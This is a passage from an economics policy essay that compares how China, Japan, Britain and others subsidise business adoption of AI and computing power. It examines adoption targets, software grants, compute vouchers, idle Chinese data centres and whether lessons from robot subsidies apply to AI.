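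The target doesn't specify whether the 70% refers to people, firms or devices, and Chinese state media have interpreted it differently. CGTN's *China unveils roadmap for AI integration across the economy* (2025) describes it as 70% adoption of smart terminals, without mentioning agents. *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society* (Lin, 2025) describes it as more than 70% adoption of AI applications in the six fields. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025) mentions both terminals and agents, and a translation on taibo.cn adds "other applications" to the 2030 target.

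These readings could give very different results. In a hypothetical town with 100 firms, the owners of 75 have a new phone with AI features, 20 firms use AI software at work, and five have an agent that handles a regular task such as checking invoices. The town has already met the 2027 target if phones count, but it is only at 5% if the target covers agents alone.

A target that includes phones can also be met with little help from policy. If people replace their phones every four years and every new model has AI features, 75% of phones will have them after three years, whatever the government does.

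The State Council addressed the plan to provincial governments and ministries, much as it left cities to carry out the robot plans. Local officials who must show progress towards 70% will probably prefer the easiest definition to meet.

The targets for factories are more specific. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, a government plan translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the government will select 1,000 "benchmark enterprises". It also calls for 1,000 high-level industrial agents, 100 high-quality industrial datasets and 500 typical uses of AI. Manufacturers are to make deep use of three to five general-purpose AI models, and the plan's call for "secure and reliable supply" suggests a preference for Chinese ones.

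Counting agents has the same weakness as East Germany's robot quota, since a simple agent counts as much as a useful one. The problem may be worse for software, because a developer can easily turn one agent into ten slightly different ones. The requirement that agents be "high-level" offers some protection if whoever judges them is strict.

The 1,000 benchmark enterprises are easier to defend. They would be a tiny minority of China's hundreds of thousands of industrial firms, so their own gains would hardly affect the economy. But if they let other firms see what worked and what failed, those firms could avoid some expensive mistakes. The number of firms selected doesn't show whether that happens.

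### Japan adds AI to a software grant

Japan has subsidised business software for small firms for years. In 2026 the government renamed its IT Introduction Subsidy the Digitalisation and AI Introduction Subsidy. *『デジタル化・AI導入補助金2026』の概要* (2026), an outline from the Small and Medium Enterprise Agency (中小企業庁), says the subsidy pays for IT tools "including AI".

Despite the grant's new name, firms can still use it for software with no AI in it. The regular grant pays up to 1.5 million yen (about $10,000) for software that handles one to three business processes, and up to 4.5 million yen for software that handles four or more. It had the same limits two years earlier, according to 中小企業庁's *IT導入補助金について* (2024).

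The regular grant normally covers half the cost. The 2026 application rules raise this to two-thirds for firms with many workers close to the minimum wage. These firms may need the money more, but software that saves an hour of work is worth less to them because their wages are low. The higher rate may therefore lead to more purchases that firms would not otherwise have made, but with less value from each.

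A separate grant for invoicing, ordering and payment software is more generous. It pays three-quarters of the cost (four-fifths for the smallest firms) until the subsidy reaches 500,000 yen, and two-thirds of any further cost. It also covers half the price of computers and tills, up to a fairly low limit.

Both grants cover installation, training, support and up to two years of cloud fees. Manufacturers qualify if they have up to 300 employees or up to 300 million yen of capital, and retailers if they have up to 50 employees or up to 50 million yen. The software must come from a registered vendor, but the outline contains no local-content clause. Firms can sign the contract only after officials approve the grant, and they receive the money after buying the software.

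| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 71,767 | 80,439 |
| Approved | 50,175 | 35,202 |
| Share approved | 70% | 44% |
| Share of grants to firms with fewer than five employees | 41% | 48% |
| Share of grants to manufacturers | 8% | 6% |
| Share of grants of 3 million yen or more | 26% | 35% |

Builders, shops and restaurants got far more of these grants than factories did. Judging by the number of grants in each size band, the programme committed between 53 billion and 95 billion yen in 2025 (very roughly $350 million to $630 million). That year it approved nearly twice as many grants of 3 million to 4.5 million yen as of 1.5 million to 3 million, possibly because vendors design packages that bring customers close to the maximum grant.

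One of the agency's case studies shows what the programme is meant to do. Tennyosan, a forestry company with 13 employees, used to survey woodland on foot, measuring trees one by one. It had looked into digital tools but was unwilling to pay the full cost itself. With a grant from the programme, it bought software that turns drone images into 3D maps, and it now needs about two people to survey a hectare instead of ten. (A different subsidy helped pay for the drone.) The company seems to have benefited greatly from software it would not have bought without the grant, but the agency presumably chose its best cases.

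### Did the Japanese grants raise productivity?

The programme's measure of success has been labour productivity. Recipients had to aim for a rise of 3% after one year and 9% after three. In a 2021 review, Japan's finance ministry told the economy ministry to set these targets more carefully and to base them on results. The finance ministry also found that some recipients had not reported their results, and called for penalties for failing to report.

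Missing reports can make a programme look much better than it is. Suppose 60 of 100 firms report an average gain of 9%, and the other 40 gained nothing and don't report. The programme would appear to have met its target, but the average gain across all 100 firms would be 5.4%. Even that figure would include gains that firms would have made without the grant.

The finance ministry was also concerned about firms that applied for grants repeatedly. In response, the economy ministry raised the targets for repeat recipients to 4% after one year and 12% after three, and said it would mark them down heavily if they sought help with the same kind of service again. One of the 2026 grants requires most firms that received money between 2022 and 2025 to draw up and carry out a new three-year business plan. Repeat grants aren't necessarily wasteful, since a firm that benefited from accounting software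 may have good reason to automate its orders next. But a firm that has already succeeded with one piece of software should need less help to buy another.

A firm that gets 1.5 million yen or more from the regular grant must now raise average pay by at least 3% a year and keep its lowest wage at least 30 yen an hour above the regional minimum. For a firm with ten employees earning 4 million yen each, three years of 3% raises add about 7.3 million yen to the firm's total wage bill, which is more than the largest grant. A firm that wasn't planning to raise wages has little reason to apply, so the condition favours firms that were already doing well and could have bought the software without the grant.

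Japan could learn more about the effects of its grants from data it already has. Officials rejected about 45,000 applications in 2025, a far larger comparison group than the Finnish study of machinery grants had. They appear to score applications, because they deduct points from some repeat applicants. If so, researchers could compare firms that just reached the pass mark with firms that just missed it. These firms should be very similar apart from the grant, so a later difference in sales or productivity would probably be due to the money. Researchers would also need results for the rejected firms, perhaps from tax records.

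### Why Britain's software discount failed

Few firms used Britain's simpler discount, Help to Grow: Digital. It opened in January 2022 with a budget of £296 million and a goal of supporting 100,000 small and medium-sized firms by March 2025, but closed to applications in February 2023. Firms had made 1,507 applications by then, according to the official evaluation, RSM UK Consulting's *Evaluation of Help to Grow* (2023). The government issued 1,377 vouchers, and firms redeemed 830 of them.

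That is less than 1% of the goal. Even at the maximum of £5,000 per voucher, the discounts would have cost about £4 million, or 1.4% of the budget.

| | Japan's regular grant, 2026 | Britain's voucher, 2022 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the cost | Half, or two-thirds for some low-wage firms | Up to half |
| Maximum | 4.5 million yen (about $30,000) | £5,000 |
| Cloud fees covered | Up to two years | Up to 12 months |
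| Installation and training | Covered | Not covered by the voucher |
| Software | Many business processes, from registered vendors | Three categories, from approved vendors |
| Number of users | 8,936 grants approved in 2025 | 830 vouchers redeemed in 13 months |

Paperwork doesn't seem to have been the main problem. In RSM's surveys, 84% of firms were satisfied with how long it took to apply and get a decision. However, many firms had never heard of the scheme. The government advertised nationally, but firms and business groups told RSM that the advertising did not reach enough firms locally. Applicants most often heard about the scheme from a software vendor.

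The scheme also offered too little choice. At first firms could choose only accounting software or customer relationship management software, which tracks customers and sales. Online shop software followed in July 2022. Some firms wanted to buy more user licences for a program they already had, but found the voucher too inflexible. Officials kept the range narrow partly because fraud in pandemic support schemes had made the government cautious. Business groups thought officials should have consulted them earlier, and that the government was slow to change the scheme once the problems were clear.

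The voucher also covered a smaller share of a firm's costs than the 50% discount suggests, because it didn't cover the time spent moving data and training staff. Several firms told RSM that moving their data or training staff had taken longer than expected. Suppose a program costs £2,000 a year, and this work takes 100 hours at £20 an hour. The voucher saves £1,000 of the first year's £4,000 cost, or a quarter. If the firm keeps the program for five years, the £1,000 is about 8% of the total cost.

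The voucher was meant to help firms that knew little about digital technology, but it did not reach many of them. A large proportion of users already knew what software they needed. According to RSM, the main benefit for these users was help in choosing, which let them start using the software sooner. That benefit is small, and £296 million is a lot to budget for it.

### How much to trust the 75%

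In RSM's follow-up survey, 75% of firms suggested they would not have bought the software without the voucher. Taken at face value, this is very high additionality. In the Finnish programme, only 15 to 35% of the subsidised spending was additional.

But only 106 firms replied, 9% of those asked, and satisfied users may have been more likely to reply. Many users already knew what they wanted, so some who said they wouldn't have bought the software might have bought it a year later.

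Some of the apparent benefits also appeared among firms that never used their voucher. About 41% of firms upgraded to other technology or bought a new kind after taking part, and RSM found this both among firms that used their voucher and among those that didn't. Some firms that didn't use it also reported higher sales. The numbers are too small for a proper comparison, but they suggest firms interested enough to apply were already investing and growing.

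The most common benefit was saving time, which 60% of surveyed firms mentioned. This is more plausible than a quick jump in sales, since many firms had only just started using the software. RSM had planned to follow firms until 2025 and compare them with a group that had no voucher. The scheme's failure and early closure ended that plan, so Britain missed most of what it could have learned from the scheme.

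### When the seller finds the subsidy

Japan approved 35,202 software grants of all kinds in 2025, about 46 times as many per month as the vouchers British firms redeemed. Japan has a larger economy and a longer-running programme with better terms, but its use of vendors probably contributes to the gap too. A Japanese firm applies with a registered vendor, which helps with the application, sells the software and provides support afterwards. Vendors therefore have a reason to tell their customers about the grant.

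The same arrangement makes cheating easier. Suppose one of Japan's smallest firms buys invoicing software for 625,000 yen. The government pays four-fifths, or 500,000 yen, and the firm pays the other 125,000. If the vendor secretly refunds the firm's 125,000 yen, the firm gets the software free and has no reason to care whether it is useful, while the vendor keeps the government's 500,000 yen. With a 50% subsidy, the vendor would have to refund 312,500 yen to make the software free, so cheating would be much less profitable.

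The Japanese programme bans such kickbacks, along with impersonation and claiming two subsidies for the same purchase. Firms that admit to misconduct must return the money with interest of 10.95% a year, according to an archive's summary of the programme's page on misuse. On a 4.5 million yen grant returned after two years, the interest would be just under 1 million yen, which would not by itself deter a firm that thought it was unlikely to be caught.

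It is harder to tell how common cheating is in Japan. For the 2023 financial year, Japan's Board of Audit (2024) reported 44 findings worth 996 million yen at the public agency responsible for the software subsidy. Of these, 43 concerned improper spending, worth 173 million yen. The agency also runs other programmes, so these figures are only an upper limit on what the auditors found in the software subsidy that year. Auditors don't check every grant, so the figures may also miss some cheating.

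South Korea has had similar trouble with its smart-factory grants. Asia Business Daily's *Supplier Companies and Small Manufacturers Referred for Investigation Over Fraudulent Subsidy Claims* reported that the government had found fraudulent claims at 112 firms in one 2024 programme, some involving paybacks or side agreements with suppliers.

British officials reduced the risk of fraud by offering a few carefully checked products, but few firms wanted them. Japan instead relied on thousands of vendors' salespeople, whom it then had to police. A programme can probably keep the advantages of using vendors if buyers have to pay a substantial share of the price.

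### How many firms use AI without a voucher

A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to a Census Bureau survey reported by Fortune in December 2026. More than 60% of computing and publishing businesses do. The United States reached this level without a national voucher for AI, so a country that introduces one now will pay many firms that would use AI anyway.

Suppose a government offers $1,000 to any firm that uses AI. Of 1,000 eligible firms, 250 already do, and the offer persuades another 50. If all 300 claim it, the government spends $300,000, or $6,000 for each additional user. If it could pay only the 50 new users, it would spend $1,000 on each. But existing users are hard to exclude because a firm can easily cancel one AI subscription and start another, whereas it's easier to tell whether a factory already has a robot.

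Price may not be what stops the other firms from using AI. If a subscription costs $30 a month for each worker, and an hour of work costs the firm $20, each worker needs to save only about 20 minutes a week to cover the subscription. A subsidy that halves the price lowers this to about ten minutes. A firm that knows how to use AI will probably save more than that, while a firm that doesn't may save nothing. The subsidy matters more if the firm needs an expensive system connected to its own data.

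Castro and Kim made a related argument about South Korea in a June 2026 newspaper column, *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation*. They oppose taxes on AI use because large technology firms can absorb higher costs while smaller firms often cannot. They want the government to help firms adopt AI, particularly small and medium-sized firms and those in services, where productivity has grown slowly. Their argument against a tax is stronger than the case for a discount. A tax would apply to every firm that uses AI, but a discount doesn't help firms that never hear of it or don't know what to use AI for, as Britain found with ordinary software.

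Companies that use AI also don't necessarily profit from it. In McKinsey's survey, published in August 2026, 37% of companies said AI had some effect on their operating profit, the same share as before. Some real benefits may be hard to see in a company's accounts. If AI saves each employee an hour a week but the company neither cuts staff nor sells more, its profit stays the same.

### What counts as using AI

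McKinsey's 37% is higher than the Census Bureau's 25%, even though a company can't profit from AI without using it, so the two surveys must cover quite different companies.

One reason is that most firms are small. Suppose 90 firms have five employees each and ten have 500. If 16 of the small firms and nine of the large ones use AI, a survey that counts every firm equally will give a figure of 25%. A survey that weights firms by their number of employees will give 84%, because the firms that use AI employ 84% of the workers. Neither figure shows what share of workers use AI.

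Whether a firm counts as using AI also depends on how the question defines it. One of the Japanese agency's case studies describes Nissei, a construction firm with 25 employees that used a grant to buy cloud accounting software, which uses AI to suggest which account each payment belongs to. Nissei cut its payroll work from five days with up to three people to one day with one person. Its manager could reasonably answer "yes" if asked whether the firm uses software with AI features, and "no" if asked whether it has developed or introduced an AI system.

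Narrow survey questions can produce very low figures. In South Korea's official survey, 0.1% of firms used AI in manufacturing. Office workers at the other firms may well use chatbots to write emails, but the figure covers only production. Comparing it with the American 25% would make AI use look 250 times as common in the United States, when much of the gap comes from the wording of the question.

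This gives governments an easy way to meet a national target. A country where 0.1% of factories use AI in production can report a far higher figure next year by also counting office software. As with China's robot density, a change in what is counted can look like greater use in factories. Figures for AI use are easier to change than those for robots, because software that businesses already have may gain AI features overnight. If an accounting company adds an AI assistant to a program with 100,000 business customers, a loose survey could count all of them as new AI users even if none had opened the assistant.

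A useful target would name the task, say what share of firms or workers should use AI for it, and be measured with the same question each year. A subsidy programme could also count how many firms renew their subscription at full price after the grant ends. Japan pays cloud fees for up to two years and Britain paid them for up to one, so the results would come fairly soon. A firm that keeps paying probably finds the software useful, although it may have been willing to pay from the start.

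## Subsidised computing power and idle data centres

Firms that train AI models, or run them for many customers, need far more computing power than an office subscription provides. They often rent it by the hour in a data centre full of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Governments subsidise this too, by paying part of the rent, building data centres or buying chips. China has done all three, and by 2025 many of its new data centres were idle.

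### How governments make computing power cheaper

A compute voucher refunds part of a firm's rental bill. Who gains depends on how scarce the chips are. When many are idle, their owners compete for customers, so the firm keeps most of the discount. When every chip is in use, the voucher doesn't increase the supply, so owners can charge more. Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research, said that Chinese vouchers would help with the cost of computing power but not its scarcity, according to OODA Loop's *China offers AI computing vouchers to its underpowered start-ups*.

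Cheap electricity reduces the cost of computing only slightly. In Inner Mongolia, green power costs about 0.35 yuan (5 cents) per kilowatt-hour. If a chip and its cooling draw one kilowatt, and power costs twice as much elsewhere, the cheap power saves 5 cents an hour. For a chip that rents for $2 an hour, that is a saving of 2.5%.

India's government subsidises the rent on chips that private companies own. By late 2025 its scheme offered about 38,000 chips at around 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour, and paid up to 40% of the cost for eligible users. The EU had selected 19 "AI factories" by October 2025. Each combines a publicly funded supercomputer with technical support, and start-ups and small firms can apply to use it for free.

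In 2025 South Korea's government budgeted about 1.46 trillion won (roughly $1 billion) to buy some 13,000 advanced GPUs, which cloud companies run for users such as universities and start-ups. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource, a pilot scheme that began in January 2024, gives researchers free computing time on public supercomputers and on services that companies donate. Free computing time is easy to waste, so officials have to judge which projects deserve it.

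### China's vouchers

At least 17 Chinese cities promised compute vouchers to start-ups, according to PYMNTS's *China Offers ‘Computing Vouchers’ to Small AI Startups*. A voucher is typically worth $140,000 to $200,000, according to *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) by FPRI, an American think tank.

In July 2025, Shanghai announced 600 million yuan ($84 million) of vouchers covering up to 30% of the cost of renting computing power, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025). At 30%, the vouchers would support 2 billion yuan of rentals. Shenzhen offered 500 million yuan a year and covered up to 50% of the rent, or 60% for start-ups, according to News Minimalist's *Chinese cities launch subsidies to enhance access to AI computing power*. Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic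 companies* reported that some small firms could get up to 80% of their rent back.

Shanghai has since increased its vouchers to 1 billion yuan a year, according to GMT8 Press' *Every year, Shanghai allocates 1 billion RMB worth of computing power vouchers* (2026). Firms there can use the computing power first and pay later, which helps those short of cash. Beijing's E-Town development zone subsidises the use of finished AI models with "model vouchers", which its platform pays in real time. It plans to speed up its compute vouchers too, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing E-Town Launches Real-Time Subsidy Platform for Model Vouchers*. Dongguan's robot buyers, by contrast, had to finish a project and pass an inspection before they received any subsidy.

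Like the robot subsidies, subsidies for computing power have favoured local manufacturers. Beijing's city government drafted a subsidy for firms that buy Chinese-made GPUs, according to South China Morning Post's *Beijing to push subsidies for local firms to buy China-made chips*. This helps Chinese chipmakers, but customers whose software runs only on Nvidia chips may not want to rent the Chinese ones.

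### The building wave of 2023 and 2024

In 2022 China launched Eastern Data, Western Computing, a national plan to put data centres in the west, where energy is cheap, and use them to serve eastern cities. It calls for eight hubs and ten large clusters of data centres, as Hanso (2025) explains in *More than Meets the AI*. A later government plan, MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, set compute targets for each year from 2023 to 2025.

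ChatGPT's success then convinced many investors that Chinese companies would need huge numbers of chips to train their own models. Developers announced more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024, and had finished at least 150 by the end of 2024, according to TechSpot. A Reuters review of procurement documents, carried by Malay Mail (2025), found that state investment in such centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. Shenzhen's yearly voucher budget and Shanghai's 600 million yuan together come to less than 5% of the 2024 figure. Much more public money therefore seems to have gone into building capacity than into helping firms use it.

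Local governments soon had doubts. They and other developers cancelled only 11 projects in 2023, but more than 100 in the next 18 months.

### Where the utilisation figures come from

Three figures for idle computing power have circulated widely, and they measure different things:

| Figure | Who gave it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% in use | State Information Centre, a Chinese government body | Ordinary processors in privately held servers |
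| Up to 80% unused | Chinese news outlets, quoted by MIT Technology Review | Newly built computing resources |
| 20 to 30% in use | Four unnamed sources, quoted by Reuters | State-backed and similar data centres |

The 5% figure has little to do with AI. It comes from a report on cloud computing and refers to central processing units, the general-purpose chips in any server, according to The Star's *Tech war* (2024). AI models run mainly on GPUs. A server that is idle most of the day can also be worth owning if the company needs it at busy times.

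MIT Technology Review brought the 80% figure to English-speaking readers in March 2025, according to AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025). The figure is "up to" 80%, so it is an upper limit, not an average. It also covers only new facilities, and a data centre that opened a few months ago has had little time to find customers.

Reuters published its estimate of 20 to 30% in July 2025. The estimate fits the 80% figure, but the two may not be independent, since people in the industry read the same Chinese press. Reuters' sources did not explain how they had calculated the estimate.

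Better evidence comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. Its *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (November 2025) reported that use varied widely between AI data centres, and singled out those led by local governments and state-owned platforms as needing to become more useful. CAICT had little reason to invent a problem with state projects, so it's safe to say that many centres were badly underused, though how badly is much less certain.

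"In use" can also mean several things. Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai computing company, distinguishes between installed chips, rented chips and chips doing productive work, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). If a centre buys 1,000 chips, installs 800 and rents out 500, which work half the time, its utilisation rate is 80%, 50% or 25%, depending on the definition, and its owner would prefer to report the highest figure.

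### Why the chips stood idle

Speculation explains some of the idle computing power. At the height of the boom, an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to train AI models, sold for up to 200,000 yuan ($28,000) on the black market, according to MIT Technology Review (2025). Traders could make money from chips without switching them on. Wallstreetcn's *The Hidden World of China's Computing Power* (2025) reported that many were still unopened in January 2025. By then the market had weakened. One project manager told MIT Technology Review that "everyone seems to be selling, but there aren't many buyers."

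Investors and local governments also built data centres without checking who would rent the chips, because they expected government bodies and state-owned firms to become customers. Local governments were competing with one another as well, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*.

Demand then moved from training models to running them (inference). According to Sixth Tone, most Chinese AI companies stopped trying to build large models from scratch and adapted existing ones, typically DeepSeek's. Owners who had expected to rent out whole clusters for training lost many likely customers, and rents fell.

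The centres couldn't easily switch to the new work. Training a large model takes a cluster of about 10,000 high-end chips that exchange data constantly, according to CAICT. A medium-sized centre is too small for that but can run models or adapt small ones. Customers who need that work often want to rent a few chips at short notice and get help with their software, but many centres had planned to rent their hardware to one big tenant.

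Another obstacle was that many centres mix Nvidia chips with Chinese ones such as Huawei's Ascend, which need different software. A customer who needs 500 identical chips can't use 250 of each instead. This is why central and western China could have plenty of computing power but too few suitable chips, as TechSpot described.

Distance from users probably explains less of the idleness in western data centres than critics suggest. The government wanted data to take no more than 20 milliseconds to travel between the western centres and their users by 2025, and many remote centres missed this target. Their delays rule out some financial trading, but a chatbot takes seconds to write an answer, so its users would hardly notice a few hundredths of a second more. Inner Mongolia is cheap and only five milliseconds from Beijing, and 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies have set up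 there, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026).

### Paying for capacity or paying for use

An idle AI data centre is expensive because most of its costs do not depend on use. Data Center Knowledge's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* quotes an estimate that a centre with 1,250 servers costs up to 1 billion yuan a year, mostly for power and depreciation. That is about 91 yuan per server for every hour of the year. If the servers work only 25% of the time, each useful hour costs about 365 yuan, or somewhat less in practice because idle servers draw less power.

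An example with invented numbers shows what this means for a subsidy. A cluster of 1,000 chips costs $40 million and lasts four years, so it can supply about 35 million chip-hours. Customers pay $2 an hour but use only 25% of the hours, or 8.8 million. The government can either pay 30% of the building cost or give customers a voucher for 30% of the rent:

| | 30% of the building cost | 30% of the rent |
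|---|---|---|
| Public cost | $12 million | $5.3 million |
| Public cost per used hour | $1.37 | $0.60 |
| Used hours that $12 million would support | 8.8 million | 20 million |

If there are enough customers, $12 million in vouchers supports more than twice as many used hours as a building grant of the same size. If there aren't, the government keeps the unspent $6.7 million. The building grant is spent before anyone knows whether customers will come.

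The grant also changes what investors build. Ignoring running costs, the owner has to rent out 20 million hours at $2 each, or 57% of the total, to recover $40 million. The grant cuts this to 14 million hours, or 40%. Investors therefore gain a reason to build clusters that they expect to rent out for only 40 to 57% of the available hours, much as a robot subsidy leads firms to buy robots that earn less than their full cost. An owner who rents out only 25% of the hours loses money even with the grant.

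Above 57% use, the building grant costs the government less per used hour than the voucher. It can also add chips during a shortage, when vouchers mostly push up rents. So a government that is confident of high demand has a reason to pay for capacity. Chinese local governments were confident of demand in 2023, but they misjudged what kind it would be.

Vouchers also subsidise computing that customers would have paid for anyway. If customers would have rented 7 million of the 8.8 million hours without vouchers, the government pays $5.3 million for 1.8 million additional hours, or about $2.90 each. It could have rented those hours itself at $2 each and given them away. Vouchers may also do little for the emptiest centres. An owner with idle chips can already cut the rent to little more than the cost of power, so if customers still don't come, price is probably not the main obstacle.

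### Beijing's response

In early 2025 China's state planner, the National Development and Reform Commission, began a nationwide review of data centres. It scrutinised projects planned after 20 March more closely and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that new projects would need an agreement with a buyer for their computing power and would have to meet a minimum utilisation rate, but did not give the thresholds.

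Requiring a buyer in advance is a sensible test, because a customer who has to pay is better evidence of demand than a forecast. The test works less well if the buyer is a state-owned firm doing what a local government wants. A minimum utilisation rate is easier to meet dishonestly, since an operator can run the chips on work that nobody needs.

The government also planned a state-run cloud service to sell surplus computing power from across the country, with standard connections between public data centres by 2028. This could help a centre that has good chips but no sales staff, though it would do less for one with unsuitable chips. Chen Yili of CAICT said that users would not need to worry about which chips they were using. But making very different chips work as one system is difficult, and some analysts doubted the plan.

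By September 2026 the service connected platforms in 31 provincial-level regions and had more than 10,000 business users and over 200 service providers, according to China Daily. The number of registered users doesn't show how many idle hours the service has sold. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reported that the industry ministry had announced it could now monitor computing power nationwide. That should make it possible to publish a proper utilisation rate.

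China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 drops the term "data centres" and repeatedly refers to "computing power", which it links to the electricity system, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). Carnegie also says China invests little in data centres compared with the United States. A country can have too many badly planned data centres and still have less useful computing power than its companies want.

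### Surplus and shortage in late 2026

China kept adding AI computing capacity, which reached 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, up 177% in a year, according to China Daily. (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second.) That growth rate implies a capacity of about 789 exaflops in June 2025. If 25% of that was in use, use would have had to grow to about 5.5 times its June 2025 level to reach 50% of capacity a year later.

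Demand has certainly grown, but it is hard to tell whether it has grown that much. Xie Rendong of Tencent Financial Cloud told a Shanghai conference in November 2026 that demand was growing three times as fast as supply. Xie also said that computing power rental had risen by 62% in the year to the first quarter, which is far slower than the growth in capacity. Companies' own use may have grown faster than rentals, and the 62% may refer to spending instead of hours. Xie's employer also sells computing services, so it has an interest in reporting a shortage.

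Zheng told the same conference that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time". Besides the mismatch in chips, Zheng blamed the lack of off-peak discounts and the distance between cheap electricity and customers. According to 郑行昱 and 牟雯波 in *从“中国云谷”迈向“世界算谷”*, even Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, still needs to improve its utilisation, although its data centres pay some of the lowest electricity costs in China.

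### Ageing chips and growing demand

Sixth Tone compares the idle data centres to the fibre-optic cables that American companies laid in the late 1990s. Much of that cable went unused for years before it carried the modern internet. The comparison fits a data centre's building and power connection, which can still be used if customers arrive years later, but it fits the chips poorly because they lose much of their value within a few years.

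In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published by the research group Epoch AI in November 2026, Li estimated that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing power grew 2.6 times. The average unit of computing power could therefore do nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, largely because of newer chips. A public cluster that provided 1% of the world's agent capacity at the start of the year would have provided about 0.2% at the end, even if none of its chips had failed.

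Newer chips help agents so much partly because they have faster memory. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and for each one the chip has to read the model and the text so far from memory. Agents often work with very long texts, so the chip has more to read for each token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of recent Nvidia chips could write about 20 billion tokens a second when inputs are 8,000 tokens long, but only 500 million when they are 128,000 tokens long. An older chip may therefore still be adequate for short questions but poor value for agents.

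On the other hand, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing only 3.4-fold. If both trends continued and applied equally to every data centre, one that was 25% full would fill in about 15 months. These trends are uncertain, because Epoch AI inferred demand from sources such as Google's token counts. They also describe the whole world, and customers will fill the best chips first.

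Suppose the $40 million cluster loses 40% of its value each year. After 15 months it would be worth about $21 million, so even this quick recovery in demand would come after the cluster had lost almost half its value. If customers took three years to arrive, the cluster would by then be worth less than $9 million.

A loss of 40% a year may be too pessimistic during a shortage. By June 2026 rents for the H100, by then an old model, had risen by about 3%. Governments that had bought such chips and kept them in use were getting good value, while those that rented had to pay more. But owning chips helps only if customers want that kind of chip. A government that rents leaves the risk that they won't to the owner, who will charge for bearing it.

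A chip's market value matters less when computing time is given to researchers for free. A student learning to train a small model doesn't need the newest hardware, and a university may have no other way to get computing power. Old public chips can be useful for this work long after commercial customers have switched to newer ones, provided the work is worth the electricity.

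## Which findings about robots carry over to AI

The case for subsidising AI use assumes that price is what holds firms back, that other firms benefit when one firm adopts AI, that officials can measure the use that matters, and that what the subsidy buys keeps its value. The robot programmes give reason to doubt the first three assumptions. The fourth held fairly well for robots, because they last for years. But firms usually rent AI, often from a foreign supplier. They can try it for very little money, and a better version arrives within months.

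### Is price the obstacle?

Most of the spending that Finland's machinery grants subsidised would have happened anyway, so price can't have been the main obstacle for most recipients. Price seems even less likely to be an obstacle for AI that a firm rents by the month, because a manager can try it on one task and cancel if it doesn't help. When Britain offered half-price business software, few firms wanted it.

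American factory managers nevertheless name cost more often than any other obstacle to using AI. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a compulsory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 plants and found that 22.8% used any AI in 2021. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), about 43% of managers said cost had prevented or delayed their use of AI. Another 28% had trouble finding a use for it, and 12% lacked expertise.

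These managers were mostly thinking of systems such as machine vision, which checks products with cameras, and they answered before ChatGPT came out. "Cost" may also include connecting the system to old machines and stopping a production line to install it. If software makes up $20,000 of a $100,000 project, halving the software's price cuts the total by only 10%. Price probably matters for AI built into a factory, but a software discount covers only a small part of the total cost.

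### Do other firms benefit?

There is little evidence that a subsidised machine helps firms other than its owner. Hirvonen and colleagues found limited evidence that such spillovers explained the Finnish results, and Ma's model does not include them.

McElheran and colleagues estimate that plants using no AI themselves had about 40% higher labour productivity if other plants in the same company used it. The figure looks far too high, but even if it were correct, it wouldn't justify a subsidy, because the company owns the plants that benefit and so already has a reason to pay for the AI.

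Know-how may pass between companies more easily with AI than with robots. An employee who has learned to check invoices with a chatbot can do the same for the next employer, using the same software. But if a firm can try AI for a few hundred dollars, it doesn't gain much from watching its neighbours try it first. The case for subsidising early users is stronger for expensive factory projects, where other firms can learn from a failure what to avoid.

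The supplier also learns from its customers and can use what it learns to improve the product for everyone. If the supplier is foreign, a government that subsidises purchases shares this benefit with the rest of the world.

### Can officials count the use that matters?

East Germany's quota produced thousands of simple devices because each counted as a robot. AI use is even harder to count, as the debate over taxing it shows. Some taxes proposed in 2026 would charge for each token a model reads or writes. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of such taxes, argues that auditors can check token use.

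*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) reports objections from Dave Friedman, who points out that AI companies write the software that divides text into tokens. A company could therefore reduce a per-token tax by dividing the same text into fewer tokens. With a per-token subsidy, it would use more tokens instead. Splitting an answer into 1,200 tokens rather than 1,000 would bring it 20% more public money.

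Friedman also says that token prices have fallen by a factor of about 200 a year. At that rate, a fixed subsidy of $2 per million tokens that covers 20% of a $10 price today would be 40 times the price a year later. A subsidy set as a percentage of the bill would avoid this, and customers would have a reason to object to padded token counts because they would pay the rest.

An inspector can at least see whether a robot is welding. With AI, an auditor may well be able to verify how many tokens a firm used, but that doesn't show whether the answers were any good. Officials would have to name a task and check whether the firm still uses AI for it a year later.

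### Does the purchase keep its value?

If a grant leads a firm to buy a robot sooner, the firm gets a machine that may work for a decade or more. When an AI subscription ends, the firm loses access to the software but may keep what it developed while using it, such as tidier records, new procedures and staff who know which mistakes AI tends to make.

Since AI is improving quickly, a firm may also be right to wait. If a system costs $100,000 to install now but will cost $50,000 next year, and would save the firm $30,000 in the meantime, waiting makes the firm $20,000 better off. A subsidy that persuades the firm to install the system now wastes that $20,000, unless the firm or its neighbours learn something worth at least as much from the early start.

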